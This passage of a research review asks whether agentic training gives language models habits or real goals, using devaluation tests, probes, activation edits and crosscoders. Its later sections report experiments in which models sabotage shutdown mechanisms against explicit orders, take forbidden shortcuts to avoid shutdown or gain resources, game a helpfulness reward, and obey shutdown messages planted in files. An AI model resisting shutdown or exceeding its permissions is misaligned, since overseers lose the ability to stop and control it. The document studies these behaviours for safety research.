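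The researchers gave every object a score for each agent and checked whether the scores predicted the agents' choices in held-out pairs. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of those pairs, even though training had never required the agents to choose between such objects.

Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. Features that appeared in both stages gained value, and they also reduced how much value the new features acquired. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. If $\phi$ lists the object's features as ones and zeros, $w$ holds the value of each feature, and $v^{*}$ is the value at which training stops, then in the simplest case training changes $w$ to

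$$w + \frac{v^{*} - \phi \cdot w}{\lVert \phi \rVert^{2}}\,\phi.$$

Suppose $v^{*} = 4$ and all values start at zero. Training on a red cross raises red and cross to 2 each. A black cross is then already worth 2, so training on it splits the missing 2 between its features, which brings black to 1 and cross to 3 and leaves red at 2. An agent trained only on the black cross would have ended with black and cross at 2 each. In the full model, some features can also gain value faster than others, as shapes tended to do compared with colours.

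In mazes, a checkpoint's preferences can depend on training that came before the latest stage. If the same is true of language models, two agent checkpoints with identical coding practice could have different preferences because their chat training differed. But the maze agents were small, shared one architecture, and were each trained with a single random seed. The model used to predict their choices also did almost as well without information about the order of the training stages.

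Consistent preferences don't prove that the agents were pursuing outcomes either. Reflexes of different strengths, such as a strong tendency to approach crosses and a weaker one to approach red things, would produce the same ranking.

### What transfer shows

Training a language model on one task can also change its behaviour on others. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans (2025) trained a model to maximise its payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent, and it learned to defect. Compared with the checkpoint from before this training, the trained model was consistently more selfish on three other measures: a game in which one player divides money, a test of how people weigh their own payoffs against others', and a questionnaire about narcissism.

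This is evidence against a narrow habit of choosing "defect" in one game. A broad habit of picking whatever gives the model more could explain the results in the tasks with payoffs, but it is a less natural explanation for the questionnaire, which has none. The training may instead have made the model's persona, the character it presents across conversations, more selfish, which would change its answers in all three.

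A broad habit seems the more likely explanation in another case. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on customer-service and assistant tasks, some of which required the agent to ask the user for missing information. The developers then noticed the model asking unnecessary questions in other conversations. If the model had been asking to get information it needed, it should have asked fewer questions when nothing was missing. Some of the questions may instead have come from gaming the reward for helpfulness, since the developers responded by penalising ways of doing that, including unnecessary follow-up questions.

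Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Nature*, found that training a language model on a narrow task can cause bad behaviour far beyond that task, but they conclude that much about how this happens is unresolved. So when a behaviour spreads beyond the task a model was trained on, that doesn't by itself show that the model has acquired a general disposition to pursue outcomes.

For the expense assistant, the experimenter could train one copy of the chat checkpoint on coding and another on web forms, then test each copy in both settings. If each persists more only in the setting where it trained, the change is narrow. If both persist more in both settings, the experimenter still has to devalue the report in the unfamiliar setting to rule out a broad habit.

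A persona can affect both habitual and outcome-directed behaviour. Training might have given the assistant the character of a determined engineer, who either never gives up on any task or works hard only when the result matters. The experimenter can check for a persona by looking for related changes where persistence plays no role, such as in how the assistant describes itself. To test whether the persona causes the extra attempts, the experimenter could instruct both checkpoints to adopt the same character.

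### Ability and response length

Agentic training also makes models better at their tasks, which can increase or reduce persistence. The chat checkpoint might stop after three attempts because it can't generate another approach, while the agent checkpoint can generate nine ways round the error. But a weak agent can also keep going because it is stuck repeating itself. In the ALFWorld runs that never came within two actions of success, Liu and Qian found that the supervised checkpoint repeated its previous action on 66.7% of steps and the reinforcement-trained one on 43.4%. Nearly all of the supervised checkpoint's failed runs were loops that changed nothing.

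The experimenter should therefore count identical resubmissions separately from new approaches. Giving both checkpoints the same short list of actions, including "submit again" and "ask the user", also makes ability matter less, because neither has to come up with a way to continue.

Ability also affects whether a checkpoint registers the devaluation message. Suppose an agent checkpoint makes 1 attempt when it registers that the report is worthless and 9 otherwise, but it registers the message in only one run out of eight. Its average for worthless reports is $\frac{7}{8}\times 9 + \frac{1}{8}\times 1 = 8$, the same result that seemed to show persistence regardless of value. Each checkpoint therefore needs its own manipulation check to measure how often it registers the message.

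One checkpoint can seem more persistent than another just because its responses are shorter. If a run ends after 12,000 tokens, a chat checkpoint that writes 4,000 tokens per attempt can make three attempts, while an agent checkpoint that writes 1,300 can make nine. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* reports a similar effect, in which the original agent often second-guessed itself until it hit the token limit, while the changed version acted. The experimenter should limit the number of attempts instead of tokens, allow enough room for every response, and record any run that a limit cuts short.

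Another control is to give each checkpoint the same recorded history up to the same point and compare how likely each is to choose one fixed action next, such as submitting the form again. This keeps response length from affecting the comparison, as in the attention measurements by Liu and colleagues. However, it leaves out the checkpoint's own reasoning, which might have led it to stop.

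## Comparing the internals of chat and agent checkpoints

Researchers can run the chat and agent checkpoints on the same recorded history and compare their activations as well as their next actions. This could help when behaviour fits more than one explanation. For example, if the agent checkpoint keeps resubmitting an expense report that nobody needs, it may not represent that the report is unneeded, or it may represent this and resubmit anyway.

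### Why behaviour may not be enough

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove limits on how well an observer can predict an agent's choices in a new environment from its behaviour in a familiar one. They assume that the agent chooses whatever is best according to its model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the familiar environment. Their main theorems also assume that the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve.

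In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. In the familiar population, 40% of patients have blood pressure at a particular level. All of them do well on treatment A, and half of them do well on B. The AI then has to treat patients who take a second drug that brings everyone's blood pressure to that level.

The familiar data don't show how the other 60% would respond after this change. Treatment A could work for 40% to 100% of the new patients, and B for 20% to 80%. The AI might expect A to be 80 percentage points better than B or 40 points worse, and both beliefs fit everything the observer has seen. Observing the AI in more environments narrows the range. If the observer knows that something about blood pressure will change but not what, past behaviour doesn't rule out either treatment.

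Bellot and colleagues extend this example to unknown goals. Suppose the AI pursues its own measure of health, which is good at least 90% of the time when the official measure is good. The range then widens, running from 82 points in favour of A to 64 points against it. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures relate, the range covers every possible difference.

The expense assistant presents the same problem. In its coding tasks, completing the task, satisfying the user and getting a success message usually happened together, so its behaviour there can't show which it valued. But these proofs concern predictions about environments that the observer hasn't tested, whereas a devaluation test puts the agent in such an environment and records what it does. The proofs also assume that the agent pursues outcomes, so they can't help decide whether it does.

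Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue more broadly that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One measure they criticise scores how well an agent's behaviour fits the hypothesis that it is maximising a particular goal. The score depends on how the researcher describes the goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. An experiment can distinguish between two of these descriptions, but the researcher can always create two new ones by adding another detail. The measure also treats the mouse as the only decision-maker. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable.

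Rajcic and Søgaard don't think looking inside the agent solves the problem. Two systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, and a mouse might find cheese while representing only "something yellow". To illustrate the difficulty, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its raw weights. The classifiers performed no better than chance.

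The raw weights of separately trained networks are hard to compare because the networks can do the same job with their units in a different order. Comparing chat and agent checkpoints should be easier, because the agent checkpoint starts from the chat checkpoint's weights and researchers can compare the two models' activations on the same text.

A probe that detects whether the user wants the report can't show whether the assistant values the reimbursement or the user's approval. But an experimenter can distinguish habit from outcome-seeking without knowing exactly which goal the assistant has. If the report no longer serves any plausible goal, an outcome-seeker that knows this should stop.

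### The comparison step by step

The researcher first writes pairs of transcripts that end just after the access error. In one transcript of each pair, the user still needs the report, and in the other nobody does. Other pairs involve a different outcome, such as a leave request. Both checkpoints process the same text in the same prompt format, because otherwise a difference in activations could reflect the format. The researcher records their activations at the same position, for example just before the next action.

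The researcher then trains two probes for each checkpoint. One predicts the outcome's identity (expense report or leave request), and the other predicts its value (wanted or worthless). If $h$ is the list of activations, a simple value probe calculates

$$\hat{P}(\text{wanted} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and moving $h$ along that direction makes the probe more confident that the report is wanted.

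Each checkpoint needs its own probes because training can change these directions. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared a small Qwen model with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. In both versions, a probe perfectly separated prompts that call for reasoning from those that call for recalling a fact. But the two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.445, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A probe trained on the chat checkpoint might therefore fail on the agent checkpoint even if the information is still there. Nabi used a reinforcement-trained version that someone else had released, so other differences in training may account for part of the change.

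Next, the researcher tests the probes in contexts not in their training data, such as room bookings and coding tasks. This helps show whether a probe has learned to detect value or just some feature of the transcripts. In Nabi's first set of prompts, length alone identified the type of prompt about 96.5% of the time. Matching the lengths reduced this to 65%. A classifier that used only word frequencies still got 96%, so a nearly perfect probe can depend mostly on vocabulary.

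In the expense transcripts, the Lisbon and Madrid claims from the devaluation test help to prevent this. If each city appears equally often in the payment message and on the form, no single word indicates whether the report is still wanted, so the probe has to use information about whether the two cities match.

The last step is to change the represented value and see whether the action changes. Starting from a transcript in which the report is wanted, the researcher replaces $h$ with

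$$h' = h - \alpha \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert},$$

choosing $\alpha$ so that the probe now predicts "worthless". The model then continues from there, and the researcher counts its attempts. The opposite edit should make a worthless report look wanted. The table gives the predictions for each step, assuming that the agent has registered the facts.

| Step | Habit | Outcome-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Decode which outcome is at stake | May work, but the choice doesn't depend on it | The information should be present, though a simple probe may miss it |
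| Decode the outcome's value | May work, but the choice doesn't depend on it | The information should be present before the choice |
| Test the probes in new contexts | No firm prediction | Should work wherever the agent weighs outcomes, if it represents value in the same way there |
| Make a wanted outcome look worthless | Attempts unchanged | Attempts fall |
| Make a worthless outcome look wanted | Attempts unchanged | Attempts rise |

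The edits distinguish between the explanations better than the probes do. An agent acting from habit may still represent the fact that nobody needs the report, because the chat checkpoint already represented such facts and training didn't reward removing them. A failed probe isn't evidence of habit, because the model may represent value in a form the probe can't detect.

Suppose an agent checkpoint makes 9 attempts when the report is wanted and 1 when it is worthless. If editing the activations reduces its attempts from 9 to 3, the edit removes 6 attempts, compared with the 8 removed by real devaluation. But an edit can damage the model's ability to fill in forms. The researcher should make random edits of the same size and check whether the model can still complete a form correctly. If random edits reduce attempts to 4, disruption explains most of the drop.

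Both checkpoints should go through these steps, since a value representation in the agent checkpoint may predate its agentic training. The training may have changed how strongly that representation affects the choice, rather than creating it. If the same apparent loss of value reduces the number of attempts by 2 in the chat checkpoint and by 8 in the agent checkpoint, the agent's persistence has become more dependent on value. If it reduces them by 2 in the chat checkpoint and doesn't reduce them in the agent checkpoint, the new persistence looks more like a habit.

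### Decoding a maze and a plan

Arghal and colleagues used probes on GPT-OSS-20B, the model whose behaviour they had tested with rotated mazes and useless keys. They recorded its activations in layers 7, 15 and 23, before and after it reasoned about a move. They studied only this model, so their results can't show which representations came from agentic training.

One kind of probe received the activations and the coordinates of a square, and predicted whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. A small two-layer network was right for about 70% of squares, and for 75.7% in 11 by 11 mazes. A linear probe was right for only 39.1% in those mazes, so a researcher who tried only linear probes would have missed most of this information.

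The two-layer probe labelled the goal's square correctly in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on maze size, and the agent's square in 72% to 100%. It also gave nearby squares these labels. When the researchers chose the most likely square for the goal and for the agent, the average error was less than two steps, even in the largest mazes. The probe was worse at recovering walls.

Arghal and colleagues then calculated the optimal moves on the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on that map. Of the moves that were not optimal in the real maze, 57.9% would have been optimal on the decoded map. They take this to mean that many of the model's mistakes came from a mistaken picture of the maze rather than a lack of commitment to the goal.

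That explanation is plausible, but the figure needs a comparison. A map with the agent or the goal slightly misplaced will make some bad moves look good by chance. The researchers could shift the positions at random by the same distances and count the mistakes those maps explain. The decoded map also explained the moves less well overall than the real maze, where about 87% of moves were optimal. Moves that looked wrong on the decoded map were usually right in the real maze (87% of them in the smallest mazes and 61% in the largest), so the model must often have had better information than the probe recovered.

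Other probes predicted the model's next ten moves. To make it harder for a probe to compute its own plan, Arghal and colleagues had it predict all ten at once, so it couldn't base each prediction on the previous one. They also compared probes with one, two and four layers. If the probes had been solving the maze themselves, the four-layer probe should have done best, but the two-layer probe did best overall.

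| What the probe recovered | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of each square | 75% | 60% |
| Next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| Distance to the goal, average error | 3.16 steps | 2.67 steps |

After reasoning, the next move and sequences of up to four moves were easier to decode, but the map and longer sequences were harder. Before reasoning, the probe got the next five moves exactly right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guesses. A researcher looking for a representation of the outcome's value should therefore check both before and after reasoning, because reasoning might make the value harder to decode and the choice easier to decode.

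But random guessing is a weak baseline. Moves in a maze often continue in the same direction, so always predicting a common sequence would do better than chance. A stricter baseline would be the same probe trained on the text of the maze instead of the model's activations.

Even perfect decoding of the goal's position wouldn't show that the agent was pursuing the goal. The position is in the prompt, and an agent that moves towards keys out of habit might represent it too. Distance to the goal is more closely related to value, because the best result from a square depends on how far away the goal is. But the goal was worth the same in every maze, so these experiments don't test whether the model represents how much an outcome is worth.

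### Editing a represented goal

Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's moves by activation patching, which replaces activations from one run with those from another. They paired mazes that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that a correct move in one was wrong in the other. They patched either the tokens that described the maze or the positions where the probes had worked.

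In 456 attempts, replacing the activations in one layer at a time never changed the move. Replacing them in every layer at once did change it, but only when done at the tokens describing the maze or just before the answer. In a control where both mazes called for the same move, replacing activations left the move unchanged in all 144 cases, so the procedure wasn't simply disrupting the model.

The patches that worked are hard to interpret because they don't isolate a representation of the goal. Replacing every layer's activations for the whole maze is almost the same as giving the model a different maze, and replacing them just before the answer may transfer a decision the model has already made.

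An experiment with a much smaller agent had a similar problem with probes. A researcher trained a network of about 5 million parameters to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft that rewards achievements such as gathering materials and making tools. Linear probes on its activations accurately predicted the agent's next achievement and the next item it would gather. But probes trained on the raw game state did just as well, because the agent's surroundings and inventory often made its next step obvious. Adding the probes' directions to the activations didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

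The researcher had more success with the weights. The researcher trained copies of the agent further, rewarding each copy for only one thing, such as killing cows or making torches, and then transplanted the weights that had changed most in each copy into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original to earn as much of the new reward as the copy did. When the researcher transplanted the weights for two rewards together, the agent mostly pursued both.

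The edit changed the agent's behavior but may not have changed its values. The weights for hunting cows might make the agent value a dead cow more, or they might strengthen a reflex to attack any cow in view. A stronger routine could also explain the torch-making, since the original agent had practised the several steps involved in ordinary games. The researcher concluded that the agent had reflexes tied to particular goals and found no sign of general-purpose long-term reasoning.

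One way to test this conclusion would be to put a cow where the agent can reach it only by first moving away. An agent with only a reflex to approach cows would get stuck, while one that planned how to reach the cow would take the detour. Similarly, an edit that makes the expense assistant try more times could have changed the value it assigns to the report or directly strengthened its tendency to resubmit. Only a change in value should also make the assistant more likely to try an unfamiliar way of filing the report.

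### Finding differences between two checkpoints

Probes can find only the information that a researcher has thought to look for. Other methods start with the differences between two models and then try to interpret them. The simplest subtracts one model's activations from the other's on the same text and averages the result over many texts:

$$\bar{\delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h^{\text{agent}}(x_i) - h^{\text{chat}}(x_i)\right].$$

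*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that activation differences between checkpoints can reveal training on a narrow task. After training on coding tasks, the average difference might mostly reflect terminals and tool calls, which would show what the assistant had practised but not whether it had learned a habit or a goal.

A better comparison for the expense assistant would start with the difference within each checkpoint. For each one, the researcher subtracts the activations for a worthless report from those for a wanted one. This cancels out anything that stays the same in both transcripts, such as the checkpoint's general response to tool calls, and leaves the effect of the outcome's value on the activations. The researcher can then compare that effect across checkpoints.

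#### Crosscoders

A crosscoder breaks the activations of two models into a shared dictionary of features, each of which may correspond to a recognisable concept. If $f_j(x)$ is the strength of feature $j$ on text $x$, the crosscoder approximates the two models' activations as

$$h^{\text{chat}}(x) \approx b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}, \qquad h^{\text{agent}}(x) \approx b^{\text{agent}} + \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{agent}}.$$

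Each feature has the same strength in both equations but a separate direction, $d_j$, in each model. If a feature's direction has length zero in the chat checkpoint but not in the agent checkpoint, agentic training appears to have created the feature.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that this inference is often wrong. The paper compared the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. A standard crosscoder marked 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat version, but most were also present to some degree in the pretrained version.

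One cause is the penalty that standard crosscoders use to keep descriptions short. Suppose a feature has a true size of 1 in the agent checkpoint and 0.5 in the chat checkpoint. If the crosscoder assigns it a size of $x$, the loss is the squared error plus a penalty of $x$. For the agent checkpoint, $(1-x)^2 + x$ is smallest at $x = 0.5$. For the chat checkpoint, $(0.5-x)^2 + x$ is smallest at $x = 0$, so the feature disappears from that checkpoint's description even though it is half as strong there as in the agent checkpoint.

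The other cause is that the crosscoder can represent one concept with different features in the two checkpoints. A feature for "this task is still needed" might look exclusive to the agent checkpoint because a combination of other features represents the same concept in the chat checkpoint.

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues calculated how much of each supposedly exclusive feature best fitted each model's activations. The ratio of the two amounts is near 0 if the feature really is exclusive and near 1 if both models have it equally. In the example with sizes 1 and 0.5, the ratio is 0.5, so the feature is not exclusive. They also trained a crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features instead of penalising their size. Its exclusive features showed almost none of these errors and included some for false information, personal questions and refusals.

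#### A model trained to use tools

*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) used crosscoders to compare the pretrained model Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call tools. The comparison didn't include a chat checkpoint. Most of the crosscoders reserved some features for each model. Those features are exclusive by design, so their exclusivity doesn't prove that the pretrained model lacked the concepts they represent.

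The reserved features that best distinguished tool use from ordinary text mostly responded to formatting, such as the markers around a tool call. When the researchers amplified one of these features in the trained model, the share of responses that named an available tool rose by 65 percentage points (95% interval 48 to 82). This was the best result among several settings. It came from only 40 prompts, and the researchers didn't repeat the test on new ones.

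In an example from Shportko and colleagues, the trained model at first said the request was unclear and asked the user what they wanted. When the researchers amplified the feature, the model made up a request to split a list of numbers and called a tool to do so. The scoring counted this as a success because the tool was one of those listed. A strengthened habit of calling tools would explain this response better than pursuit of the user's goal, since the model had to invent the goal. But this is a single example, and the researchers didn't vary the value of the outcome.

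They also found that merely replacing the trained model's activations with the crosscoder's approximation of them, without amplifying anything, raised the average tool score from 19% to 50.1%. Researchers who edit the expense assistant through a crosscoder therefore need to compare its attempts with those of a version that uses the approximation without the edit.

The two checkpoints may represent mostly the same things. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) used crosscoders to compare a pretrained model with versions trained by imitation and by reinforcement, and most features were shared in both comparisons. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that where a reinforcement-trained model ranked a different token first, the original model had ranked that token about second on average. If agentic training works the same way, the chat checkpoint may already have ranked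 "submit the form again" second after an access error.

#### Moving activations between models

Researchers can also copy activations from one checkpoint into the other while both process the same transcript. If copying the agent checkpoint's activations makes the chat checkpoint resubmit the form more often, those activations contain something that promotes persistence. Copying from a late layer may transfer only the choice to resubmit, not what led to it, so researchers need to try each layer.

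Copying only the effect of devaluation would tell us more. The researcher takes the agent checkpoint's activations for a worthless report, subtracts those for a wanted one, and adds the difference to each checkpoint while it processes a transcript with a wanted report:

$$h' = h + \left(h^{\text{agent}}_{\text{worthless}} - h^{\text{agent}}_{\text{wanted}}\right).$$

Suppose this reduces the chat checkpoint's attempts from 3 to 1 but leaves the agent checkpoint's at 9. The agent checkpoint would then contain information about value that can still affect the chat checkpoint's choice but no longer affects its own. This would be good evidence of habit, especially if devaluation also has no effect on the agent checkpoint in ordinary tests. If neither checkpoint responds, the test is inconclusive, because the edit may have been too small or in the wrong layer. The chat checkpoint may also fail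 to respond because training has rotated the directions, as in Nabi's comparison.

The best place for these edits is where the checkpoints choose differently. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* found that disagreements occurred mainly where the original model was uncertain. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a reinforcement-trained model and its pretrained original differed in their greedy choices at about 4% of positions on mathematics problems. Using the trained model's choice at those positions and the original's output everywhere else recovered 90.5% of the improvement from training. For the expense assistant, the key position may be the first word after the error, where the assistant begins either resubmitting the form or writing to the user.

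### Tests that remain for chat and agent checkpoints

None of these studies decoded an outcome's value in both a chat checkpoint and an agent checkpoint, changed that value, and measured persistence. So it is still unknown whether agentic training creates new representations of value, makes existing ones matter more, or adds habits that bypass them.

*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) describes a useful pair of models for such a test. Both started from the same 32-billion-parameter checkpoint and then had reinforcement learning on code. One wrote a single chain of reasoning and submitted its answer without tools, while the other worked in a terminal for up to 72 turns. Comparing both with the original checkpoint could help separate the effects of working through tools from those of reinforcement learning in general. The match isn't perfect, because the model without tools trained for 8,000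 steps, while the terminal model trained for 4,000 steps with longer transcripts.

Researchers would also have to find an edit that works in models of this size. Arghal and colleagues couldn't redirect a 20-billion-parameter model by changing one layer at a time, even when the information was only the position of a goal in a maze. The value of an expense report may be harder to isolate, since it depends on what the user wants, what has already happened and what the report is for. It would make sense to test an edit first on a checkpoint that clearly makes fewer attempts when the user says that nobody needs the report. If the edit can't reproduce that drop, its failure to change a more persistent checkpoint wouldn't be evidence of habit.

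## Shutdown resistance as a case for combining the tests

An agent resists shutdown when it acts to keep running after someone with authority over it has told it to stop. Some language models do this in experiments, and researchers disagree about why. These models could be following a habit of pushing past obstacles, trying to finish their task, or trying to preserve themselves. No single test design described so far can show which explanation is right, and studies of shutdown resistance have used only some of these designs.

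### Palisade's experiments

The best-known results come from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. A model worked through simple maths problems on a computer, and a notice partway through warned that the computer would shut down. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism and kept working. Some did so in up to 97% of trials (95% interval 96% to 98%), even though the prompt explicitly told them not to.

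That rate is the highest and isn't typical. In Palisade's first experiments, in 2025, Grok 3 and Claude 4 Opus never resisted. Palisade also tried increasingly firm instructions to allow the shutdown, the last of which said to put allowing it above every other instruction. Firmer wording reduced resistance but often didn't end it in OpenAI's reasoning models. One of them, codex-mini, prevented the shutdown in 47% of trials although the prompt told it to allow it even with the task unfinished.

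Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is surprising because OpenAI trains its models to put developers' instructions ahead of users'.

Two other changes in 2025 concerned the model's survival. OpenAI's o3 resisted less when asked to let "the machine" shut down instead of "yourself", but other models did not. Every model Palisade tested resisted more when warned that this was its only copy and that it would never run again if it shut down.

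### Google DeepMind's investigation

A Google DeepMind team including Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda rebuilt the experiment and read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning. They ran about 1,000 trials of each version and counted how often the model went straight ahead with the step that led to shutdown.

| Version of the test | Gemini went straight ahead |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown in advance | 7% |
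| Prompt says a shutdown may come and the model must comply | 84% |
| Prompt gives shutdown priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| Same priority, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

Gemini complied in 7% of trials. The team counted any other action as non-compliance, including an attempt to hand in its answers early, so the other 93% may include trials in which Gemini did not fight the shutdown. Palisade, by contrast, counted only successful interference. The prompt that gave shutdown priority also told the model to carry on with the step that led to shutdown, because the team had noticed that Gemini sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from clarifying how to comply.

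When the prompt said only that the model must comply, Gemini's reasoning in the failed trials always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. The team concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive. o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting under the prompts that gave shutdown priority, with no failures in 500 trials each. The true failure rate could be as high as 0.6% after 500 trials without a failure, or 0.3% after 1,000.

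### The reply, and what remains in dispute

Palisade replied that the same instruction about priority had not eliminated resistance in every model it tested. The DeepMind team tried Palisade's clarified wordings in its own environment and found that they reduced resistance less than DeepMind's did. Palisade also said it had never attributed the behaviour to a general survival motive. Both sides agree that something like a drive to complete the task explains much of the resistance.

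Nanda separates two things that people call self-preservation. In the first, a model resists shutdown because shutdown would stop it from finishing a task. In the second, training has given the model a general tendency to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. He thinks the first, together with instruction-following, fully explains the shutdown experiments, and that they provide almost no additional evidence of the second.

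A critic in the same discussion objected that shutdown resistance is worrying even without a lasting wish to survive. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so a model could work this out afresh in every session and resist each time. Nanda answered that if people can set the goal in each session, they can also add a constraint that puts complying with shutdown first. They disagree about how well such constraints will hold as models improve, and these experiments can't settle that.

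The control in which shutdown came after the maths problems supports the task explanation. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini always complied once they had nothing left to finish, although shutdown threatened their survival just as much.

Palisade's warning that the model would never run again increased resistance, while DeepMind's warning that the model would be wiped had no effect. These results can both be right, because DeepMind added its warning to a prompt that already produced complete compliance, and a weak preference for survival might not overcome such a clear instruction. Adding the warning to the prompt that produced 84% compliance would be more informative. Another possible explanation for Palisade's result is that models took such a dramatic claim as a sign that they were in a story.

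### What this says about the four hypotheses

Resistance during the maths problems is consistent with all four hypotheses. If the resistance is a habit, the trigger could be narrow, such as problems arriving one by one in a terminal, or as broad as any obstacle to an unfinished task.

The sentence giving shutdown priority changed the model's behaviour dramatically, but it also changed what the user wanted, so the result need not show sensitivity to surface cues. Suppose a model tries to do whatever the user cares about most, and believes there is a probability $q$ that the user cares most about the maths. It should continue if $q$ is above one half. A vague request to allow shutdown might leave $q$ at 0.6, while an explicit ranking brings it close to 0. The model would then go from always continuing to always stopping, even though it doesn't care about the wording as such. A habit could produce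 the same change if the model had also learned to stop when it reads such explicit instructions. This objection applies to devaluation by instruction generally.

Moving an instruction to the system prompt comes closer to a pure cue test, since the words stay the same. A model pursuing the developer's priorities should have become more obedient, but the models became less obedient. This suggests that some cue affects their behavior, though moving the instruction also changes how recently the model has read it. An experimenter could control for this by keeping the order fixed and changing only the label that identifies who gave the instruction.

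If an agent resists shutdown while its task is unfinished but not once it is finished, that counts against a habit triggered by the shutdown notice alone. This result can't distinguish a broader habit, triggered by the notice and an unfinished task together, from the pursuit of an outcome, because finishing the task removes both the habit's cue and the reason to resist. Distinguishing the two requires testing the agent on a task that is unfinished but worthless.

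### Cancelled tasks and useless shortcuts

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing test of a worthless task. It inserted a shutdown request into recorded agent sessions and recorded what the model did next. Agents could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. The sessions came from two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations. Seven models each received six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 sessions, for a total of 63,000 tests.

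Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. One of the six requests said that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes. Models failed to comply with this request least often in all three datasets, even though it was the only one that didn't directly order the agent to stop. On SWE-chat the rate was 0.3%, compared with 2.7% for a plain request to stop. One would expect this of agents that continue because the work is worth finishing.

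But a single model accounts for most of that difference. Qwen 3.8 27B ignored 18.2% of the plain requests on SWE-chat, which contributes 2.6 of the 2.7 percentage points when averaged over the seven models. In a separate run on the two coding benchmarks without signatures, the message that a human overseer had ordered a halt produced the lowest rates, not the cancellation. The six messages also differ in tone, urgency and apparent authority, so the comparison varies more than the value of the task.

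Compliance can also be a reflex. Biyani and colleagues planted the overseer's message in files and query results that agents read during their tasks, where an agent should not obey it. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, and Qwen stopped in none. Gemini was also among the models that usually complied with genuine requests, but this may partly reflect a tendency to stop whenever it reads such a message. Stopping after a cancellation therefore isn't enough to show that an agent has weighed the value of its task.

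In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) varied usefulness more directly. Their seven office and engineering tasks each had an official procedure and a shortcut. In some tasks the shortcut kept a system running past a planned shutdown, and in others it obtained money or computing resources. Each task had eight versions, and they ran ten models three times on each, for a total of 210 runs per version across the seven tasks. The rates below follow from the counts and differences they report.

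| Version | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, official route open | 1.9% |
| Forbidden, official route open, success critical | 1.9% |
| Forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6% |
| Permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Permitted but useless | 0.5% |

When the researchers made a permitted shortcut useless, models almost stopped taking it. This response to a changed contingency is the best evidence here that expected outcomes matter. Models took the shortcut more often when the official route was blocked, but that rise is harder to interpret. They may have taken it because it was now the only way to succeed, or because an error on the official route triggered a habit of trying something else. In 74 of the 83 shortcut runs that a later audit confirmed, the model had tried the official route first.

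Calling success critical had no effect, but this is weak evidence about whether models respond to value. Models completed 98.9% of tasks when the official route was open, so they hardly needed the shortcut however much success was worth. To test that, the researchers would have had to raise the stakes in the version where the official route was blocked. Two Gemini models also produced 66.3% of all the shortcuts, so the averages reflect those two much more than the other eight.

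### The missing conditions

Neither Palisade Research, in the variations it described in 2025, nor DeepMind, in its tests, made the unfinished maths worthless or varied its value over several levels. Neither team compared the same model before and after agentic training. In *Help keep AI under human control*, Palisade acknowledges that behavioural research has mostly shown that a behaviour can occur, and says it plans to vary prompts, environments and model versions systematically.

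The table shows how resistance should change from a baseline in which the task is wanted and unfinished. These predictions apply to an agent that sometimes resists in the baseline and understands each change to the setup.

| Condition | Closest existing test | Broad habit | Protecting the task | Protecting itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless task | Cancellation message (Biyani and colleagues) | Unchanged | Falls | Unchanged |
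| Finished task | Shutdown after the maths (DeepMind) | Falls if the trigger is unfinished work | Falls | Unchanged |
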